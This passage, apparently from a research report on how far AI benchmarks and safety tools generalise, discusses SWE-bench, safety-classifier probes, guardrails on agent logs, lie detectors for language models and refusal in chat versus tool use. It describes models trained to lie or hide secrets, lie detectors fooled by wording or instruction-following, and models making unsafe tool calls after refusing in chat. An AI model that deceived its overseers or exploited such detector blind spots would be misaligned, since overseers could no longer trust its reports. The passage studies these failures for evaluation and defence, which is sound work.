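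OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. It named no successor and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. One newer candidate is Meta's ProgramBench, from May 2026. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that models must rebuild 200 programs, using each program's documentation and a copy they can run but not read. SWE-bench Verified is still in use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page marks the benchmark "Flawed" but still describes how the group runs it, and the SWE-bench maintainers still list it among their leaderboards.

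### From a dataset's name to a model's label

A benchmark's name can become a claim about a model without anyone stating a falsehood. Researchers built SWE-bench from fixes to 12 Python projects but named it after software engineering as a whole. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500-task version as a measure of the "ability to solve real-world software issues". It also tied software engineering ability to the company's risk levels for autonomous AI, so the name came to matter for safety decisions as well as marketing.

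Someone then runs a model and reports the percentage of tasks it solved, without mentioning Python, Django, bug fixing or the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model search and edit files. Brand and Denain note that a custom scaffold raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2%, so the percentage describes the model and its tools together. A "solved" task also does not always mean work that is good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review changes that had passed the tests, and reported that many would not be accepted.

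According to OpenAI, the percentage became a standard figure in announcements of leading models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that AI labs promote their models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. A buyer who sees a high score beside the words "software engineering" has no reason to connect it with Django in particular.

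Raji and colleagues recorded a more extreme case. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, consists of eight language tasks in English. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on it in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

### Training data shaped like the test

When a benchmark score helps sell a model, the developer has a reason to train on data that resembles the test. Each type of task counts towards the score according to its share of the test, regardless of how often users need it. Suppose extra training on Django bugs raises a model's success on Django tasks by 20 points. Its SWE-bench Verified score then rises by nearly 10 points, because Django makes up nearly half the tasks. A company that writes Java gains nothing unless the skill transfers. This can happen without any test questions in the training data, so a check for leakage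 wouldn't detect it.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, use that title phrase for gains on targeted tests without matching gains elsewhere. To study how they arise, they trained a small language model from scratch, with 0.6 billion parameters, under four conditions:

- A, the baseline, used broad and varied data throughout.
- B used the same data but kept the learning rate, the size of the training steps, relatively high throughout.
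- C replaced the first half of the data with a random tenth of it, repeated ten times.
- D kept all of the first half but had another model rewrite the text in simpler, more common words and convert all the code to JavaScript.

C and D returned to the baseline data for the second half. Zou and colleagues then examined the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One of their measures was the share of weight matrices with a statistic, α, between 2 and 6, a range that researchers associate with good training. This share ended at 78.6% for A, 61.2% for B, 81.3% for C and 77.2% for D. They conclude that a model largely recovers from repetition but that a loss of variety leaves lasting traces. But on this measure D ended only 1.4 points below A, the baseline, while B, which had a different learning rate, ended more than 17 points below it. Their evidence for lasting damage comes more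 from differences in particular layers.

The paper's abstract says that benchmark-aligned data improves narrow scores while limiting broader development. The four-way experiment can't establish this, because the researchers report no benchmark scores for its models and none of the conditions used data modelled on an actual benchmark. They describe conditions C and D as simplified stand-ins for what benchmark-focused data selection does.

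The evidence on scores comes from three vision-language models of similar size from different developers. AndesVL-4B slightly beat Qwen3-VL-4B at answering questions about documents (96 against 95.3) and charts (87.8 against 84.6). But on two tests of mathematics with images, it scored far lower: 27.1 against 51.6 on MathVision and 21.2 against 65.3 on DynaMath. One would expect this pattern if AndesVL's training had concentrated on documents, but the models also differ in many other ways, and the paper itself calls the comparison correlational.

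In a separate experiment, the researchers removed duplicate instructions within individual training examples and reported the resulting scores. Scores improved in four of five groups of tests. The largest gain, almost 11 points, came nearly entirely from one keyword test out of the four in its group. Because the researchers removed only duplicates, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of narrowing what the data covers.

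### When a narrow test predicts more than it covers

A defender of SWE-bench Verified could accept all of this and still find the score useful, because models that are better at one task tend to be better at many others. If the models that fix the most Python bugs are also the best at Java, a buyer can use the Python score to choose a model for Java. On this view, a benchmark is useful if its scores rise and fall with the wider ability, even if it tests only a small part of that ability.

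Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page has evidence that a single scale goes a long way within the benchmark. The lab took the results of 134 AI systems on all 500 tasks and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams. This gives each system one ability, θ, and each task one difficulty, z, and makes the chance of success depend only on the difference:

p = σ(θ − z)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the 67,000 results and used it to predict the rest. Given one success and one failure at random from the held-out results, the model assigned the success a higher probability about 94% of the time.

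A system's results on some of the tasks predict its results on others well, though part of that accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. But all 500 tasks are repairs to the same 12 Python projects, so this can't show that the score predicts work on compilers or in other languages, as a defender of the broad label needs it to. To test that, researchers have to compare scores across benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of the papers they reviewed included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

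Even a strong correlation across benchmarks has been shown only for the models that researchers have compared, and it can break down if a developer trains a new model to do well on one of the tests. AndesVL's lead on documents was not evidence that it was good at mathematics. A correlation is also better evidence of how models rank than of what they will score. The top model on Python may well be the top model on Java too, but solving 80% of the Python tasks doesn't mean it will solve 80% of the Java ones.

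### What the contents leave open

Counting a benchmark's tasks can show whether it covers a subject at all. SWE-bench Verified contains no Java, so its score doesn't measure skill in Java. Task quality is harder to judge. Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were invalid, while OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks implies that at least 16% of all 500 have serious faults.

Even a careful count of a benchmark's tasks can't show how a model would do on the missing subtypes. A model that has seen plenty of Java in training, for example, might write it very well. SWE-bench's maintainers offer a multilingual set of 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, which would at least test whether success in Python carries over to other languages.

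Bohacek and colleagues tested one of their leads, a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" that was associated with poor results in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave the model a logic puzzle ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It was right eight times without the names and three times with them. They call this direct evidence of a weakness with foreign names, but the sample is small and comes from a single puzzle. They also didn't try English names, so names of any kind might have made the puzzle harder.

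## Safety classifiers and lie detectors tested on kinds of data they had not seen

To find out how a model handles a kind of data missing from its training, someone has to test it on that data. Researchers sometimes train a classifier on all but one kind of data in a training set, then test it on the kind they left out. At other times they test a finished classifier on a kind of input its developers didn't use in training. They have done both with safety classifiers and with lie detectors, which try to tell from a language model's internal activity whether it is lying.

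### F1 and AUC

For a safety classifier, the F1 score combines recall, here the share of unsafe examples caught, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier that misses most unsafe prompts gets a low F1 even if every prompt it flags is unsafe.

F1 also depends on what share of the test examples are unsafe. A classifier that catches 80 of 100 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of 84.2% if the test includes 100 safe prompts. With 900 safe prompts, the same classifier raises 90 false alarms instead of 10, and its F1 falls to 59.3%. A rule that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7% on a test that is half unsafe.

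Most classifiers give each example a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. AUC, short for "area under the curve" and also written AUROC, leaves the threshold out:

AUC = P(a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one)

If a safe and an unsafe example get the same score, AUC counts the pair as half correct. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the classifier tends to rank safe examples as more suspicious than unsafe ones. The share of unsafe examples doesn't affect AUC, which makes it easier to compare across tests. But anyone who deploys a classifier has to pick a threshold, and a classifier that ranks examples well may still flag nothing at that threshold.

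### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious examples include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions planted in emails or other material that an AI agent reads). The harmless examples include company emails and ordinary questions to chatbots.

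The classifier was a *probe*. It classified each prompt from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the prompt, rather than from the text itself. Fomin's main probe multiplied each activation by a learned weight and added up the results. The language model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers usually evaluate such a classifier by cross-validation. They pool and shuffle all the examples, split them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. The training and test data therefore both include examples from every dataset. The probe had an AUC of 0.996 when tested this way.

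Leave-one-dataset-out testing changes how the data is split:

1. Set one whole dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Use it to score every example in the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until each dataset has had its turn, then calculate one AUC from all the scores.

Fomin merged one very small dataset into another that used the same prompts, so there were 17 rounds. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Pooling could account for part of the rise, because the 17 probes were trained separately and may not score on the same scale.

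The accuracy figures for single datasets avoid that problem. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on other examples from the same dataset with one trained without that dataset. The gap ranged from 1.2 points (97.9% against 96.7%) to 25.4 points (94.5% against 69.1%) and exceeded 16 points in four of the six. The comparison is a little rough because the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset.

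With three other language models in place of Llama, pooled AUC still fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The result for a single dataset could also change completely from one model to another. When Fomin withheld from training InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections aimed at agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of them and a probe on Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Both probes had trained on the same examples, so nobody could have predicted the difference from a record of the training data.

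### How easily a probe can recognise the source

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset an example came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations that the main probe used.

Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. Together these eleven supply about 61% of the examples, and a classifier can label them correctly just by recognising the source. Two more datasets are over 90% malicious. A classifier that used only the source of each example, and always predicted that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time. The data therefore encourages shortcut learning, and ordinary cross-validation rewards it because every source in the test data is also in the training data.

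That doesn't prove the probe took the shortcut. The largest gap, 25.4 points, was on a dataset split evenly between malicious and harmless examples, so knowing the source doesn't help predict the label. Fomin looked at the 50 sparse features with the most weight and found 14 that were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data. Removing them changed the pooled AUC by 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem, such as giving some examples more weight, changed the results by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

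Fomin ran two of Meta's finished guardrail models on the same collection. The table shows the share of each kind of attack that they flagged and the share that Fomin's own probe flagged at a strict setting, again with the tested dataset withheld from the probe's training.

| | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
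| Injections in outside material | 27.4% | 37.3% | 53.1% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 15.2% | 100.0% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard was much better than the probe on harmful requests in conversation, the kind of case it was trained for. Someone who knew only that both Meta products are guardrails could easily pick the wrong one.

### The same harm in another format

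A safety classifier may also have to detect a familiar kind of harm in an unfamiliar format. For example, an attempt to leak private data can appear as a direct request to a chatbot or as one tool call in a long log of an agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well existing classifiers perform when the format changes in this way.

Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small classifier for prompts and responses, had an F1 of 85.2% on ordinary prompts from the WildGuard test, its best result on prompts, and between 74.7% and 78.8% on three other prompt tests. On ATBench, a collection of agent logs, its F1 was 9.8%. PolicyGuard-4B, which detects violations of a stated policy, scored 87.6% on its own task and 7.1% on the agent logs.

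| F1 | Trained for | Agent logs (ATBench) | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent logs | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| UniGuard-0.6B | Several formats | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |

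An F1 of 9.8% means that precision or recall was below 10%. Unless unsafe logs were very rare in the test, recall must have been the low one, so the classifier missed more than 90% of the unsafe logs.

The label determines whether this is a coverage gap in the sense used here. A developer who offers a classifier "for prompts and responses" hasn't claimed that it can judge agent logs, but a reasonable reader would expect it to if the product page says "guardrail for AI applications".

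UniGuard, in the last row, is Pham and colleagues' remedy. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, kept the original prompts and responses where there were any, and had a language model rewrite each case in three ways, as a longer conversation, a log of one agent, and a log of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B further on the resulting data. As well as teaching the model to label each example correctly, the training pushed it to represent different versions of the same case similarly and penalised confidence that its accuracy didn't justify.

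Average F1 on the three unfamiliar tests rose from 23.6% to 68.7%. The same model trained on the same data with only the usual objective reached 55.7%, which accounts for about 32 of the 45 points gained, so most of the improvement seems to have come from seeing the cases in more formats rather than from the special training methods. On the original task, F1 on ordinary prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points on average.

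These figures have limitations. Pham and colleagues chose the tests on which their own model looks good, and they had to convert some of the other classifiers' labels into "safe" and "unsafe" to compare them. UniGuard's training data already included synthetic agent logs, so only the layout of the ATBench logs was new to it. The F1 score of 66.4% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the logs are unsafe. If half are, flagging every log would score just as well. The rise from 9.8% to 66.4% means that the model flags far more logs, but F1 alone doesn't show how much better it has become at telling unsafe logs from safe ones.

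The policy tests are stronger evidence of transfer, because UniGuard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench rose by about 60 points even though its added training data wasn't designed around outside policies. Pham and colleagues claim only that UniGuard performs better across the formats they studied, not that it can handle new kinds of harm.

### Four topics removed from training

A topic missing from the training data can hurt a classifier much less than a missing format. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained two versions of a small classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The first was trained on all the training data in WildGuardMix, a dataset that sorts its unsafe prompts by topic. The second was trained on the same data after they removed every example of four randomly chosen topics.

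| F1 on the topic | Topic in training data | Topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

Three of the four topics transferred almost perfectly. The second version could recognise violent requests even though its training record contained no examples of violence, so a reviewer who inferred from the record that it couldn't would have been wrong.

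The three successes were probably easier than they look. One of the topics that stayed in the training data was "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which is very close to the withheld topic of false information. Requests involving violence or fraud also tend to contain words that would be alarming under several other topics. A request for copyrighted text may look like any other request for text, because the problem is who owns it. Islam and Surdeanu also trained their classifier to pick out the words that make a prompt unsafe, and it was worst at this on copyright prompts, even with full training data.

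They call an F1 of 62.2% reasonable for a topic the model had never seen. But each topic's test probably contains only unsafe prompts, since the dataset gives topics only to unsafe prompts. If so, precision is automatically 100%, which makes F1 higher than recall and the result look better than it is. An F1 of 62.2% would then correspond to a recall of about 45%, down from 77%, so the classifier would have missed more than half of the copyright violations.

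The withheld prompts in this experiment came from the same collection as the rest, so only the topic changed, while the style and labelling rules stayed the same. Leaving out a whole dataset changes all three at once. Islam and Surdeanu also tested across datasets and found larger losses. On the test set of ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, the largest version of their classifier had an F1 of 78.6% when trained on ToxicChat, 70.0% when trained on AEGIS2.0, and 61.7% when trained on WildGuardMix. So not every gap does the same damage, but four topics and one kind of classifier aren't enough to conclude that topics generally matter less than sources.

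### Lie detectors and the lies they learn from

Most of the lie detectors researchers have tested this way are also probes. They look for a pattern in a model's activations that distinguishes lies from honest answers. Researchers hope these probes could catch lies that nobody could spot by reading the conversation, such as when a model denies knowing something it knows. They commonly define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and take the model's belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

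Training a lie detector requires examples of lies, and the easiest to produce are lies told on request. Some detectors are trained on scientific facts that each appear twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Others are trained on simple true and false statements about cities, scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive someone, or chatbot answers that contradict what the model has been told. DolusChat, the largest of these datasets, covers lies of fabrication, omission and exaggeration.

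"Lie detector" is a broad label for a probe trained on any one of these. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests such detectors on several kinds of lie. As Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, describe it, the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by four open models. They list the results of the benchmark's own probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

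| Kind of lie | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trying to convince the user of something false about itself | 1.00 |
| Lying about facts in a setting that encourages it | 0.95 |
| Lying about its own conduct in an insider trading scenario | 0.93 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.45 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

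The detector did very well where the setting encouraged the lie, which was close to its training data. On the other three kinds it did worse than chance. An AUC of 0.12 means that when it compared a lie with an honest answer, it rated the honest answer as more deceptive about 88% of the time.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in a different model, Mistral Small 3.1, where five types of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denials of hazardous knowledge. They suggest that the model represents direct fabrications and denials made under safety pressure in opposite ways.

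A simpler explanation may be that the detectors respond to wording. Of the 139 lies of this kind from Llama, 125 deny knowledge, while nearly all the honest answers claim it. Al Zami and colleagues calculated that just checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916, without any access to the model's internals. A probe that treats "I don't know" as a sign of honesty will therefore misclassify almost all of these replies, while one that treats it as a sign of lying will score very well on them but will also classify the model's honest admissions that it doesn't know as lies.

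They also trained a probe in the same way at the middle layer of Llama instead of an earlier one. This raised the AUC on these denials from 0.12 to 0.936 but lowered it on insider trading from 0.93 to 0.338. At the benchmark's threshold, which allows a detector to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the middle-layer probe flagged none of the 139 lies, even though it usually ranked them above the honest answers.

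### More kinds of lie in the training data

The evidence is mixed on whether adding other kinds of lie to a detector's training data helps, as it should if narrow training data is the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained detectors on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. No single kind of lie gave the best results on all four, and the mixture wasn't best on any. But they used only 1,000 training examples, didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance, and took all three kinds of lie from DolusChat, which doesn't resemble the benchmark much.

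Al Zami and colleagues got a more encouraging result with six datasets, five from Liars' Bench and one of honest and dishonest instructions. Probes trained on a single dataset had an average AUC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five. When probes were trained on five datasets together and tested on the sixth, the average was 0.850. Variety therefore helped when the training lies were of the same general sort as the test lies, though the average was still clearly below 0.983.

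Their own detector uses no examples of lies from the benchmark. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the average difference between its activations in the two kinds of role. The detector's average AUC was about 0.90 on Llama and on Google's Gemma 3 but 0.44, worse than guessing, on Qwen 2.5, so a method that transfers across kinds of lie in one model may not work in another.

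Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how many of a model's layers a lie detector could read. Access to more layers did not always help the detector detect kinds of lie that were absent from its training data.

### Eight detectors and 15 characters

In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier lie detectors on answers that models gave while playing a role, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They made up 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and wrote about 100 questions for each. Three models answered every question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. A person checked all 8,916 answers.

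In the first test, each answer followed the instruction that had produced it. Most detectors did well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all the false answers followed an instruction to play a character and all the true ones followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a detector could separate them perfectly using only the instruction. In a second test, the researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same instruction to play the character.

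They then built three more tests to find out what the detectors were responding to. In each, they took something that usually goes along with truth and reversed the relationship:

- *Likelihood.* Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. Here, earlier examples in the conversation make the false answer more probable.
- *Persona belief.* The model plays someone who privately believes something false, but has no instruction to say it.
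- *Compliance.* The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. If the instruction asks for square brackets, for example, the correct sum is in round ones.

The results for Llama were as follows, with each detector described by its training data:

| AUC | Role-play, different instructions | Role-play, same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
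|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "honest" and "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "honest" and "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers about cities, then "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
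| Truthful and dishonest chat answers (DolusChat) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes and no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The training data for the detectors in the second and third rows differs mainly by one word in the instruction. With both answers under the same instruction, one detector scored 0.82 and the other 0.44. The word may not be the cause, because the detectors also turn activations into a score differently, but a buyer comparing short descriptions of their training data would have had little reason to expect a gap that large.

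On the compliance test, seven of the eight detectors fell below chance, most of them far below. They seem to score answers that follow instructions as honest. The eighth scored 0.96, but it ranked nearly everything backwards on two of the other tests, so this looks like luck. The DolusChat detector was the steadiest of the eight on role-play but the worst on compliance, so the role-play tests alone would have made it look reliable.

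von Klinski and colleagues trained a ninth detector themselves. They started with simple true and false statements and added questions for which an instruction demands the wrong answer, so that obeying and telling the truth pull apart. It scored 0.98 on both role-play tests and 1.00 on the other three. The perfect scores say little, since they designed the training data to separate exactly these things, as they acknowledge. The role-play result is more impressive because the training data contained no characters.

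Even so, three tests can't cover every misleading cue. On Google's Gemma 4, the detector that uses the question "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three, but its AUC on role-play under a shared instruction was 0.17, so something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the errors.

### Is a model in character lying?

An actor who says on stage that the Earth is flat isn't lying. If the same is true of a model playing a flat-earther, then a lie detector should not flag what the model says, and the low scores on role-play aren't failures.

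von Klinski and colleagues deal with this by definition. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and they kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and consistently. Their reason is practical: a user who reads a false answer is misled whether or not the model was in character. That is a good reason to want a detector of falsehoods that the model could have corrected. It doesn't show that such falsehoods are lies in the usual sense, and a developer who promises only to detect lies could fairly say that role-play is outside the claimed task.

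Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, take the objection further. A model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs while playing it. A model trained to say false things may have come to believe them, or may repeat them without any belief. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If most of these models were not lying, some of the poor results for lie detectors, and some of the good ones, come from tests that mislabelled answers as lies.

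This objection applies less to the compliance test, because that test involves no character. But a wrong sum in the correct brackets isn't clearly a lie either, particularly if the researchers wrote the answer rather than the model. The test does show that a detector's score can track whether an answer follows instructions, even when that differs from whether the answer is true.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to build a test without the problem. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model hiding a belief about the user's gender could reveal it through the grammatical forms it chose when translating sentences into French. On such tasks, the models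 trained from the two base models acted on the hidden belief in 60% and 78% of cases.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.50. Three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models told because a prompt asked them to, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. So the drop remains even when there is reasonable evidence that the model is lying.

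A fourth detector, a language model that reads the reasoning, scored 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected the lies by checking that the reasoning revealed them.

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether the detectors failed because of the models' extra training or because of the kind of lie. They used instructions to give ordinary models the same secrets about the user's gender, without extra training. Two of the three detectors were still close to chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The third, which works by asking the model whether it lied, scored 0.85 on the instructed secrets, which suggests that the extra training caused its failure. Scores on the trained models alone couldn't have separated these causes.

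### What withheld data can and cannot show

Leaving out a dataset, as Fomin does, tests a training method rather than the probe a developer would release, which would normally be trained on all the datasets. The test estimates how well a classifier trained this way will do on a dataset that nobody has collected yet, provided that the new dataset differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. Fomin warns that the test will be too easy if the datasets were made in similar ways. If they don't resemble what users send, the estimate may be too high or too low.

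A low score doesn't show why the classifier failed. A withheld dataset can differ from the others in topic, style, length and format, and in what its makers counted as malicious. If two groups of annotators disagree about whether a rude joke is unsafe, a classifier trained on one group's labels will score lower on the other's, even if it detects everything it was trained to detect. The lie detector researchers came closer to identifying causes because they changed one thing at a time, for instance by placing a true and a false answer after the same instruction.

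A high score applies to the kind of data that was withheld, and to other kinds only as far as they resemble it. The classifier that had never trained on violence still recognised it, but that result would have been a poor guide to accuracy on copyright. In the earlier formula, a withheld-data test replaces part of the unknown accuracy u with a measurement and leaves the rest unknown.

Outsiders can rarely run the experiment on a commercial product, because they can't retrain it. They can give a finished classifier a new kind of input, as Pham and colleagues did, but then they have to trust the developer's description of the training data. Pretraining may also have included the supposedly new data.

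These tests all use fixed collections of examples, so none of them measures what happens when people deliberately try to get past a classifier. Fomin says that a small gap between ordinary and leave-one-dataset-out results doesn't mean a classifier is safe against attackers.

Withheld data also becomes less useful as a test once researchers have used it to design a detector. Al Zami and colleagues designed some of their deceptive characters after seeing an earlier method fail on denials of hazardous knowledge, so they say the dataset of those denials was part of development. They put more weight on lies they hadn't used in designing the detector. On one such set, from Llama, their detector scored 0.977 and an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.971, a difference too small to be meaningful.

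## Refusal compared across chat, tool use and languages

Outsiders can test a finished chatbot by sending it the same harmful request in a setting that its refusal training probably covered well, such as a chat in English, and in one that the training probably covered less, such as a chat in Amharic or a task that uses software tools. If the chatbot refuses in the first setting but complies in the second, the label "refuses harmful requests" is too broad for it.

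### Requests that models refuse in chat and carry out with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each request has a chat version, in which the model has no tools, and a tool-enabled version, in which it has five tools for that field, such as ones that place a trade, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. They compared the two settings on 384 harmful requests in each of five open models.

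Another AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether each chat answer was a refusal. For tool calls, the researchers wrote 20 fixed rules, one per tool. Each rule is a small program that checks the values the tested model filled in and flags the call if, for instance, they request protected health data, omit a required approval, or contain a word such as "evade".

Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*, the share of requests refused in chat whose matched tool-enabled run makes an unsafe call:

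conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in chat and makes unsafe calls on 20 of those 80 when it has tools, its conditioned divergence is 25%. The other 20 requests don't count, so a model can't get a high figure just by refusing very little in chat. With ordinary prompting, the results were:

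| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Conditioned divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice Llama's. Someone choosing between them on their chat scores would have missed this difference.

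All five models were less likely to make an unsafe call on requests they had refused in chat, though for Qwen the difference was small. The figures in the table imply that Qwen made unsafe calls on about 62% of the requests it had not refused in chat, compared with 52% of those it had. For Llama, the two figures are about 48% and 23%.

Command R's low figure is less impressive than it looks because the model seldom uses its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

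The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The table averages over three versions. Two of them were a neutral description of the model's role and a version with an explicit safety reminder:

| Conditioned divergence | Neutral | Safety reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 11% |
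| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% |

A reminder is easy to add, and it removed nearly all of the problem for Gemma but had almost no effect for Mistral. Each figure is based on at most 128 requests. The chat version also included the reminder, which may have changed which requests the model refused there, so the two columns don't necessarily describe the same requests.

### Tools or wording?

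The chat prompts in this benchmark never mention tools, while the tool-enabled prompts name specific ones. The wording therefore changes along with the access to tools, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone. Rewording a request can change a model's answer even within chat, so answers to two chat versions would probably diverge somewhat too.

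The rules for unsafe calls are also crude. Some depend on keywords such as "contraindicated", which a model might use in a sensible note about a drug. The rules could also miss a harmful call worded blandly. They flagged only 1.4–3.4% of the runs with harmless requests, so false alarms are unlikely to explain a figure like 52%, although such words probably appear more often when the request is harmful. The five models are fairly small or fairly old, so their rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

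Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, dealt with the wording problem more directly. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tasks for AI agents, and left the text of each request unchanged. Then they altered the surroundings in steps:

1. The model answers in an ordinary chat, without tools.
2. A system prompt tells the model that it is an agent, but it still has no tools.
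3. The model can see the relevant tools, but the instructions tell it to reply in prose.
4. The instructions tell it to carry out the request with a tool.

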